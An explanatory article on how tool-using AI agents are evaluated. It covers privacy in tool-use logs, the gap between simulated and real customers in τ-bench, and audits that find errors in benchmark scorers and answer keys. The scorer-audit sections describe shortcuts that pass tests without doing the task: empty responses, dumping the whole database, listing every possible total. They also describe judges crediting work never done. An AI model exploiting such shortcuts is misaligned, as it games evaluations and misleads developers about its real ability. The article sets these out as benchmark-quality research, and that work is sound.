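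Publishing the logs would show how common each kind of request is, but a log of tool use can reveal more private information than a chat log. When a user asks an assistant to move a dentist's appointment, the record contains the message, the arguments of the call and the calendar's response, which may list everything else the user is doing that day. The record may also include the names and addresses of other people who never used the assistant or agreed to share their data.

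Removing names often doesn't make a log anonymous, since a workplace, a date and a flight can together identify someone. Removing other details can make a query unsolvable, for example if the publisher deletes an order number that a tool needs. If the publisher replaces it with a made-up number, the stored responses have to change to match. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep logs secret, because the function definitions in them describe how the companies' internal systems work.

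The WildToolBench team used the log samples only as examples and published the new dialogues. This protects users much better than releasing the logs, but a language model can still copy a detail from an example into its output, and the paper reports no test for such copying. The experts who rewrote the dialogues would probably have noticed an obvious case, such as a full name and address, but not an ordinary-looking sentence that a real user had typed. Keeping the logs private also means that nobody outside the team can check whether the three patterns describe them fairly.

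A company could publish the share of its requests that need one call, several calls, a clarifying question or no tool at all, which would reveal far less than publishing the conversations. Outsiders could then reweight existing scores as in the calculation above. The company could also do this reweighting privately before choosing a model. If its staff classified a random sample of 400 requests, each share would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points.

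## τ-bench with real people in place of simulated customers

WildToolBench fixes its user messages in advance, so they don't depend on what the model does. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and writes each message in response to the conversation so far. Several teams have examined whether simulated users behave like people, and two of them had real people do τ-bench's tasks.

### An agent, a customer and a database

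*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) makes an agent the customer service assistant for an online shop (115 retail tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). The agent has 15 tools in the shop and 13 at the airline for reading and changing a database of fictional customers, orders and flights. It also receives a policy document with rules, for example that customers can exchange an order only after delivery. The tools are ordinary programs, so they don't have outages, and the changes they make stay in the database.

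The simulated user, originally GPT-4, follows written instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the user plays Mei Davis, a customer who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts.

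When the simulated user ends the conversation, a program checks the final database and the agent's messages. The database must be identical to the expected one, so the return of the water bottle must be the only change. The messages must contain the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1, so the agent must pass both checks for r to be 1.

This check works only if each brief leads to a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore tested each brief with an agent and rewrote it until they found no ambiguity. As a result, the tasks leave out customers who haven't decided what they want. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated user's willingness to go through with the request is also a fixed input, whereas a person who hears that an exchange costs extra may decide against it.

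Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent passed c of n attempts, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k passed attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any k. An agent with 6 passes in 8 attempts has a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%. GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail attempts, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Some of this inconsistency may come from the simulated user, which words its messages differently each time.

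### 451 people and 31 simulated users

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants held 495 conversations with an agent based on GPT-5.2, three for each of the 165 tasks. The team then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent. Four of these models were small ones that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour.

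Each participant read the brief, chatted with the agent and typed a stop command when they thought the task was finished. They then filled in a survey about whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, and whether they would use it again.

GPT-5 checked whether the participants had played their parts properly, and the team kept only the conversations it accepted. In a trial on 51 conversations labelled by one of the researchers, GPT-5 accepted 36, of which 34 were good, and rejected 6 other good ones. If GPT-5 tends to reject curt or careless participants, the remaining conversations make people look somewhat more cooperative than they were.

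### How people talk to the agent

The simulated users were wordier and more polite than the participants. The table compares people with GPT-4o in the customer's role.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change plan or make an alternative request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

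In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote, "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273." GPT-4o finished in three turns and the participant in eight, partly because the agent couldn't identify the participant at first. In an airline task, the agent and the customer mixed up the reservations. The participant replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to a reservation the agent had just said was for a different trip.

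Zhou and colleagues counted most of these features with word lists and text patterns, without checking whether a message followed a mistake by the agent. The last row of the table therefore shows how often customers change plan in general, not how they respond to errors.

Other simulated users erred in the opposite direction. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, expressed uncertainty in only 3.0% of its messages. It expressed certainty in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people. No single instruction, such as "sound less sure", would correct both models.

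The participants were acting, but there is similar evidence from people with their own needs. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones between users and chatbots in 16 areas of use. The simulated users again struggled to reproduce the friction real users bring, which could make test results too optimistic.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine six comparisons between simulated users and people into the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100. The scores for people come from comparing the three groups of participants with one another, so they show roughly how well a perfect simulator could do. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest USI of the 31 models.

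| Component | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | Length, politeness, repetition, punctuation | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern (D2) | How much detail the customer gives, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification (D3) | Uncertainty, questions, objections | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Error reaction (D4) | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
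| Outcome calibration | The agent's success rate on easy and hard tasks | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Evaluation (Eval) | Survey ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| USI | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The first four components use the Dice coefficient. If M is the simulated users' figure for some feature and H is the people's, the score is

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) ≈ 48 for polite messages and only 7 for short messages. Each component is the mean of the scores for several such features.

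For outcome calibration, the team sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (share of tasks at level b) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|,

where p_sim and p_human are the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. Eval is 100 minus the average difference between simulated and human ratings, as a percentage of the rating scale. The index is then

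USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

The evaluation score of 97.4 for people looks too high. It implies that ratings differ by an average of 2.6% of the scale, but one step on a five-point scale is 25%, so two strangers would have to give the same rating about nine times out of ten. The figure may come from comparing group averages. Even if people scored only 75 on this component, their index would be about 89, still far above 76.0.

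A simulated user can have a high index and still produce inaccurate benchmark scores, because outcome calibration is only one of the index's six components. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of 60.3, but its calibration error, 0.081, was the same as that between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had an index of 73.5 and an error more than twice as large, 0.172. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations to compare simulation methods, and similarly found that the methods that sounded most human didn't always reproduce the agent's successes and failures with people. A benchmark builder therefore has to test both how human a simulated user sounds and whether it reproduces those outcomes.

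### Higher pass rates with simulated users

The GPT-5.2 agent passed 63.6% of its conversations with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Its pass rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users than with people. The 77.8% is an extreme case, the highest of 31 results, but the human figure has a margin of error of only about 4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 14-point gap.

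The agent did worse when the four specially trained models played the customer than when people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following a complicated brief, not to greater realism. A simulated user can make the test harder just by forgetting its order number, so a low pass rate isn't evidence that the simulated users are realistic.

Newer models in the customer's role seem to make the test even easier. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates of 82.4% to 84.4% for a GPT-5.5 agent with three leading models as customers, and 63.6% with people. The GPT-5.2 agent had the same 63.6% pass rate with people. If that figure comes from the earlier study, part of the gap of about 20 points is due to a better agent rather than easier customers.

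The choice of simulated user can also distort comparisons between published scores. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent had an average reward between 0.644 and 0.796, depending only on which model played the customer. Simulated customers of different quality can also lead to similar rewards. On a set of telecom tasks, the agent scored 0.947 with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini as the customer, although the two models scored 0.474 and 0.737 on the benchmark's own measure of user quality.

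### Eighteen tasks in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of the retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. They recruited about 40 people for most of their nine groups, and each person did four tasks. They removed personality instructions from the briefs so that participants would talk normally. In Zhou and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants had to play the character in the brief. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a similar adaptation of tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, where one brief tells the user to be "a mysterious person".

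To choose the tasks, Seshadri and colleagues ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked three tasks at each of the six possible results, from no successes to five, so the simulated pass rate was 50% by design. With American participants, the agent passed 45.2%. The averages are close, but the differences were larger at some simulated pass rates and went in both directions. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated pass rate of 60%. The calibration error was 15.1 points.

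Part of this error comes from how the team selected the tasks. They used the same five runs to set a task's level and to calculate its simulated pass rate, so the calibration error would have been above zero even with a perfect simulation. For example, an agent with a 30% chance of success on a task has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing all five runs. The task then counts as one that always fails, and any later test is likely to give a better result, even with the same simulated user. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by measuring difficulty as the average over all their simulated users.

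The most important result is that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% of those by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 participants. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A benchmark that simulates only one kind of customer can't reveal such a gap.

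The team also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users to see who had caused the failure.

| Cause of the failure | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

People caused most of the failures in their conversations, for example by misunderstanding the task or carrying out only part of it. The table doesn't distinguish between groups of participants, so it doesn't show what caused the gap between dialects. The agent may have misunderstood some speakers more often, or those speakers may have departed from their instructions more often.

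### When the customer and the database disagree

Zhou and colleagues found that participants considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants were therefore slightly more likely to report success after a failure than after a pass. If the 63.6% pass rate covers all 495 conversations, about 180 failed and 315 passed, and participants agreed with the benchmark about 53% of the time.

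The participants were certainly wrong in some cases. They could see the conversation and some traces of the agent's tool calls, but not the database or the expected result. If the agent exchanged Mei Davis's chair for the second-cheapest model and told her it was the cheapest, she would have no reason to complain until she compared prices herself.

τ-bench's grading can also be wrong. It accepts only one final database state per task, although some requests have more than one reasonable solution, and audits have found errors in the expected results.

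In other cases both verdicts can be correct, because an agent can do its job without giving the customer what they wanted. When a participant reported that company policy had ruled out the request and that the agent had explained this clearly, the conversation passed the benchmark's check 81% of the time. The 33% probably includes many of these refusals.

A participant can also depart from the brief. If someone playing a customer with two requests forgets the second, the agent may handle the first perfectly and leave the customer satisfied, but the conversation is scored as a failure because the database lacks the second change. Seshadri and colleagues found that customers caused most of the failures in conversations with real people, which suggests that this is common, although their study tested a different agent.

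This complicates the comparison between 63.6% and 77.8%. The 63.6% partly reflects an agent struggling with the terse, incomplete messages that real customers also send. It also reflects participants who didn't follow their script, which real customers don't have. The study shows that simulated users raise the pass rate, but not that the agent would fail 36% of a shop's customers.

Participants also rated the agent's efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance nearly the same whether the conversation passed or failed the benchmark. Having a language model fill in the survey doesn't measure people's opinions accurately either. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete, but it rated the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%.

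### Telling a simulated user to act like a person

Zhou and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of describing human behaviour in the prompt. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Human-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
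| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Uncertain messages | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the model less polite and slower to give details, as intended. But it also doubled the uncertainty, which had been about right, and reduced emotion, which it was supposed to increase. The agent's results moved further from its results with people. Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results when they told GPT-4o to be less polite. The calibration error fell for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but rose for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians.

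Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, gave simulated users examples to copy instead of general descriptions. They built 7,275 profiles from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, most with quotations from the person's messages. One instruction is to repeat words for emphasis, as in "the most the most famous food".

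In a test on 600 WildChat conversations, GPT-4o judged whether the simulated user matched the original person in five respects. The profiles raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched 93% of the time with or without a profile. The average for the other four, which concern personality and style, rose from about 7% to 33%.

The team then used the profiles in τ-bench. GPT-4.1 powered the agent, and six models simulated the customer. The table gives the average pass rates.

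| Customer's instructions | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Original brief, including mood and manner | 48.7% | 61.4% |
| Task only | 48.3% | 68.4% |
| Task and a real person's style | 45.1% | 64.9% |

Removing the instructions about mood made the retail tasks considerably easier. Some models exaggerate the mood they are given. Told to be "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B added stage directions such as sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote, "I'm really upset right now." The difficulty of such a task therefore depends on how the model simulating the customer expresses the mood.

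Adding a real person's style lowered the pass rate by just over 3 points on average, but the effect on individual models ranged from a rise of 7.3 points to a fall of 15.5. Across repeat runs with different profiles, a model's results typically spanned 8.0 points on airline tasks and 5.9 on retail tasks, so the average drop is smaller than the variation between runs.

Some of the new failures reveal a weakness in the agent. A customer with a terse style asked it to cancel "the reservations as listed", and it cancelled four instead of two without checking which ones the customer meant. But in another task, the agent failed because the simulated customer didn't follow its instructions. The customer was supposed to demand a refund five times and then give up without cancelling the booking, but it had a hesitant, agreeable style and accepted the cancellation at the first offer.

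Zhu and colleagues call the profiles a "realistic stress test". The profiles are more realistic in style, but the team did not run the τ-bench tasks with real people, so it is unclear whether the lower pass rates are closer to those agents would get with real customers. People may also write differently to a general chatbot than to an airline that has lost their booking.

Training a simulator may work better than prompting one. Phan and colleagues trained a small model on human conversations, including some in which people had recorded why they sent each message. They also rewarded it for reproducing 13 common habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through. In their comparison, the agent's pass rate was within 10.3 points of the pass rate with real people when the simulator had been built to simulate users, and at least 14.9 points away when it was an ordinary model. Here too,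 it is unclear which agent the pass rate with real people belongs to.

### What paid role-players can't show

Both studies paid participants to pretend to be customers, so nobody could actually lose a refund if the agent made a mistake or get a better deal by arguing. Real customers might be more persistent because they need the result, or less patient because no one is paying them to finish. All of Zhou and colleagues' participants lived in the United States, and 89% spoke English as their main language.

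Each study tested only one agent with people, so neither can show whether simulated users put agents in the wrong order. If simulated users raised every agent's pass rate by 14 points, a company could still use the benchmark to pick the best agent. But if an agent asks good questions, its pass rate might fall much less than others' when customers are terse, and a test with talkative simulated users would undervalue it. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that five simulated users kept roughly the same ranking. That test didn't rank agents, though, and the people in the comparison had still talked to GPT-5.2.

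Three conversations per task are enough to estimate the overall average, but too few to estimate the success rate on any single task precisely. If two of three people succeed at a task, the true rate could easily be 40% or 90%.

### Simulated users for every task, people for some

Zhou and colleagues would keep simulated users, which they consider valuable for fast and repeatable development. They propose that developers measure the gap by systematically checking the results with people. Seshadri and colleagues add that benchmarks should report results with several simulated users and, where possible, compare them with results from a diverse group of participants.

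One way to do this is to run simulated users on every task and have people do a random subset. The difference on the subset can then correct the full result:

corrected pass rate = simulated rate on all tasks + (human rate − simulated rate on the subset).

Suppose an agent passes 78% of all tasks with simulated users. On the subset also run with people, it passes 76% with simulated users and 62% with people. Subtracting that 14-point difference from 78% gives a corrected figure of 64%.

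One hundred human conversations are enough to detect a large gap, since a pass rate near 64% would have a margin of error of about 9 points. To choose between two agents whose pass rates differ by 5 points, people would need to hold about 700 conversations with each before the difference exceeded the margin of error, or somewhat fewer if both agents face the same tasks. Developers would also have to measure the correction again for each new agent, since one that handles terse customers better will have a smaller gap.

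## An audit of the scorers in four benchmarks

When a customer in a τ-bench conversation says the task succeeded but the run fails the database check, someone has to read the whole record to find out which is right. In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues published a review of the full records of 496 runs on four benchmarks. Three expert reviewers read the user's request, the tool calls and responses, the changes to the environment and the final message, then decided whether the model had achieved what the user wanted. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs, or 18.5%.

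| Benchmark | Scorer | Model | Runs | Disagreements | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | Program compares calls and the state of a simulator | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| τ²-Bench, retail | Program compares databases, with extra checks on messages | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |

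The error rates have margins of error of 5 to 9 points. LiveMCPBench's rate is clearly higher than τ²-Bench's, but the difference between τ²-Bench and MCP-Atlas could be due to chance.

An error rate alone doesn't show whether a pass rate is too high or too low. Of the 11 disagreements on τ²-Bench, eight were false negatives (the scorer marked a successful run as failed) and three were false positives (it marked a failed run as successful). The official pass rate was therefore about 4.5 points too low (a net 5 of 112 runs). The paper doesn't give this split for the other three benchmarks, so LiveMCPBench's 29 errors could have shifted its score by as much as 30 points or by almost nothing.

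### How the team chose and read the runs

The paper is unclear about which runs the reviewers read. One passage refers to "each flagged instance" and another to every task. The error rates would be too high if the team had selected suspicious-looking runs, and too low if it had assumed that unflagged runs were scored correctly. Selection is unlikely to matter much for LiveMCPBench, since 95 tasks is the whole benchmark, or for the retail tasks, since 112 is nearly the whole set. But the paper doesn't explain how the team chose 200 of BFCL's thousands of tasks or 89 of MCP-Atlas's 1,000.

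Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), who audit a benchmark for voice agents in *VAmoS Part Deux*, are more open about this. They checked 228 calls, often targeting suspected errors, and state that the share of errors they found is therefore not an unbiased estimate.

The review took 89 hours in total, or 10.8 minutes per run. If all three reviewers read every run, each averaged less than four minutes per run, which isn't long for a record with many calls. The paper doesn't report how often the reviewers disagreed before settling on a verdict. When Iskander and colleagues labelled ToolBench queries, they agreed only moderately on whether a query was solvable, so expert verdicts can't be assumed to be correct.

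The audit also tested only one model per benchmark, so it can't show whether scoring errors change which model comes first. A model that writes very short final messages, for example, might fail text checks more often than others.

### Is the answer $708 or $1,628?

In one example from the audit, a customer asked the agent to cancel two flight reservations, XEHM4B and 59XX6W, and to give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. It had made all five expected calls, and the database ended in the expected state. However, the scorer required the final message to contain the text "1628", a total that includes reservations the customer was cancelling. The run failed, but the reviewers judged that it should have passed.

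The paper labels this example retail, but τ²-Bench's retail tasks concern an online shop that doesn't sell flights. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon study that includes an audit of τ-bench's answer keys, lists reservation XEHM4B among the airline tasks. So either the "retail" sample included airline tasks or the example came from a different set of runs. If the sample included airline tasks, the 9.8% doesn't describe the retail tasks alone.

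Cuadron and colleagues also found another error in the answer key for this reservation. The agent has to upgrade the ticket before cancelling it, and the key lists an upgrade to economy, but they read the policy as requiring business class. If the later audit used a version with the old key, an agent that matched every expected call made the wrong upgrade, and its run should have failed for that reason rather than for the missing "1628".

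### Passing because nothing changed

In the audit's main example of a false positive, a customer asks to return two orders. The agent transfers the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The database stays the same, and the run passes.

An unchanged database can pass only if the answer key also leaves the database unchanged, so the key can't have included a return. Vaghasiya and colleagues treat this as a gap in the scoring rules, but it may have been intentional. Cuadron and colleagues describe correcting the key for a retail task that also involves two orders. The original key had the agent return the items and then transfer the customer to a human, apparently because of a dispute over where the refund should go. The corrected key omits the return. If this is the same task, the agent was right to transfer the customer and the scorer was right to pass the agent. The audit doesn't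 give the order numbers, so we can't tell whether it is.

Stronger evidence for the general problem comes from τ-bench, which includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

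This makes an overall airline score hard to interpret. The 38% corresponds to 19 of the 50 tasks. An agent that scores 60% passes 30 tasks, which could be those 19 plus only 11 of the 31 that require a change, or 35% of them. Reporting the two groups separately would reveal this.

Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent can pass some tasks by printing the entire database. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the scorer checks only whether certain text from the database appears somewhere in the agent's messages. An agent that listed every possible total would also pass the kind of check that failed the answer of $708.

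### Other failures of fixed rules

Vaghasiya and colleagues looked more closely at 50 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks, in which the model's calls change a simulated system. The official scorer marked 25 of them as failed, five because the model gave an empty response and 20 because the simulator's final state didn't match the expected one.

Some of these 20 were real failures, in which the model left out a required action. In others, the states differed only in punctuation or in details irrelevant to the task. For example, a scorer that compares whole calendar entries might fail a run because of an automatically generated note, even if the title, date and time are all correct. The scorer also ended some attempts before the model could correct a mistake. The paper doesn't say how many of the 20 were real failures or give a separate error rate for the Live queries that companies and developers contributed.

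Zhu and colleagues turned such problems into a checklist for benchmark builders. If a scorer compares states, builders should check that the ground truth includes every state a successful run could produce, that the scorer also checks for unwanted changes elsewhere, and that the expected state is complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by accident. If the scorer matches text, they should check that it handles equivalent wordings and words such as "not". If it uses an LLM judge, they should provide evidence that the judge is accurate and consistent and agrees with people.

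The team applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their scoring, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. In OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because the scorer looked for parts of web pages that had since changed. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points. A scorer that depends on live websites can go out of date, as ToolBench's tools did.

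The checklist also recommends an automatic solver that completes each task, which would show that the task is possible and that the scorer accepts at least one correct solution. Builders should investigate odd results in early trials. If agents always fail an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

### Correcting the answer keys

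Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors in the answer keys limited scores to about 70% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 92% on its retail tasks. They corrected the keys, rewrote vague instructions and tested three models on both versions.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
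| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first on the airline tasks after they were corrected. The three original scores are close enough that their order could be chance, but GPT-5 leads Qwen3 by 20 points on the corrected tasks. These models date from 2025, so the comparison is evidence about the benchmark, not about which model is best today.

Correct scoring explains only part of the increase in scores. Removing a 70% ceiling could add at most 30 points, but GPT-5 gained 33.6. Cuadron and colleagues had found that the instructions for 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks lacked necessary details. One simulated customer has to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the scorer accepts only one. A real customer may be just as vague at first but can say which card they mean when asked. Adding such details makes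 the test fairer but also makes the requests easier to handle.

The list of corrections also includes faults that probably never affected a verdict. Some answer keys contained an unnecessary calculation or look-up, neither of which changes the database. The number of tasks with a faulty key is therefore higher than the number that a correct agent would fail.

Other evaluators have dropped the faulty tasks instead. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard page that cites *SABER*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems. The highest accuracy on the page is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 that Princeton HAL kept for its main results. The removed tasks may also have been harder than average, so bad scoring may not explain the whole increase. Results on the smaller set are also noisier, with a margin of error of about 15 points for a score near 80% from a single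 run.

Sierra, which develops τ-bench, has also made corrections. Its June 2025 announcement of τ²-Bench, *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, describes a full check of the simulated customers, some of whom had ended conversations too early. Cuadron and colleagues found that the errors in the airline and retail answer keys remained. Sierra's announcement of the next version, *τ³-Bench* (2026), reports fixes to incorrect expected actions and ambiguities in the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of the fixes came from outside audits, especially Amazon's, and several came from Anthropic. τ²-Bench's lead author, Barres, dates the τ³-Bench release to 18 March 2026.

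The audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues came out four months later, but its paper refers to τ²-Bench and doesn't specify whether the runs used the corrected tasks, so some of its 11 disagreements may concern faults that the maintainers had already fixed. Old versions can also stay in use for a long time. Users who follow the instructions in EvalScope's *tau2 bench* install release 0.2.0 of the benchmark, so they get later fixes only if someone updates the instructions.

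### How LLM judges fail

An LLM judge can accept differences in wording that a fixed rule would reject, but it makes other mistakes. Vaghasiya and colleagues found cases where the judge credited a model with work the model hadn't done, a particular risk in MCP-Atlas, where the judge reads only the final answer. They also describe "rubric drift", in which the criteria for the same task change from one evaluation to the next.

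LiveMCPBench's criteria changed because of OpenBench, the software the team used to run it. For each task, OpenBench first prompts a language model to write a list of key points that a successful run must meet, then prompts the judge to decide whether the run met them. For the task of summarising trends on WeChat Reading in a PDF, one list might include the exact folder named in the query, while another might mention only the PDF and its word cloud. A run that saved the file in the wrong folder would fail under the first list but could pass under the second.

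People wrote out the necessary steps for each task, but OpenBench uses these only if the model fails to produce a list. Its default judge is GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than the benchmark's developers recommend. The 30.5% error rate therefore applies to this set-up, and a stronger judge with fixed criteria might do better.

Replacing the judge with a program wouldn't necessarily reduce the errors. In the audit, BFCL's fixed rules had a higher error rate than MCP-Atlas's judge, although the two benchmarks have different tasks. Meyer and colleagues compared the two methods more directly by giving a program and two LLM judges the same 744 checks, such as whether the agent had stated the right amount before taking a payment. The better judge agreed with the program on 99.1% of them. When the team reviewed the disagreements, the judges were right in seven cases and the program in eight. The program's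 errors all came from misreading speech, such as confusing a postal code with a quantity. Unlike LiveMCPBench's judge, these judges had precise instructions about which value to look for and where.

Over whole calls, where every check counts, each judge agreed with the program on 85 of 88 outcomes, or 96.6%.

### Twenty-three runs of the same test

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran all of LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 of 95 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

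Much of this variation is what one would expect from such a small number of tasks. If the result of each task varies independently, the standard deviation of the score is at most

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 points, where p is the mean score and n is the number of tasks. This would account for about three-quarters of the variance. Because 23 runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, independent chance could even account for all of it.

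The 4.7 points is a maximum, though, because it assumes the model has the same 69.4% chance of passing each task. Tasks that it always passes or always fails add no variation. If LiveMCPBench has many such tasks, part of the remaining variation must come from something that affects several tasks in the same run, such as an outage of an online service that they all use.

The spread of 18.9 points also overstates how much two scores typically differ by chance, because the gap between the best and worst result grows with the number of runs. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, the expected gap is about 21 points among 23 runs but only about 6 between two. Still, two single-run scores would have to differ by about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If each score were the average of ten runs, a difference of 5 points would be enough.

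Other benchmarks with few tasks have the same problem. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmark software, reports a score of 58.0% for one run of GPT-5 on τ²-Bench's airline tasks, with a standard error of 7.1 points. There are more than twice as many retail tasks, and the standard error on those is 3.6 points.

The 23 runs don't show how much of the variation comes from the judge, because each time the model attempted the tasks again and OpenBench generated new key points. Either could have changed the result. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that separating these effects would require scoring the same recorded runs repeatedly, both with fixed key points and with new ones.

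### Tool-Veritas

Vaghasiya and colleagues also offer their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which gives them an interest in finding faults in the others. Its scorer first uses a program to check the facts, such as whether a calendar contains the new event. An LLM judge then assesses only what a program can't easily check, such as whether the agent explained the result clearly. The judge can't pass a run that failed the first step, so a confident final message can't make up for a missing event. If a call fails, the agent has a limited chance to correct it, and the benchmark records first-time successes separately from repaired ones.

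In a test with six models and 70 tasks, the scorer agreed with experts on 401 of 420 runs, or 95.5%. All 19 disagreements were false negatives. Agreement on the four audited benchmarks was 69% to 90%, but the team notes that this isn't a controlled comparison because the tasks and models were different.

The tasks also seem to have been easy, which makes high agreement less impressive. The experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, so a scorer that passed every run would have agreed with them 87% of the time. Tool-Veritas does much better, and it didn't pass any of the 55 runs that the experts failed. But with only 55 such runs, a scorer that wrongly passed one failed run in 50 would still have about a one-in-three chance of passing none of them.

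The scorer's errors were also unevenly distributed between the models. According to the experts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 66 of the 70 tasks and GPT-4o mini completed 64. The scorer matched the experts' judgments on every Sonnet run but wrongly failed six of GPT-4o mini's, so the difference between the two models grew from two tasks to eight.
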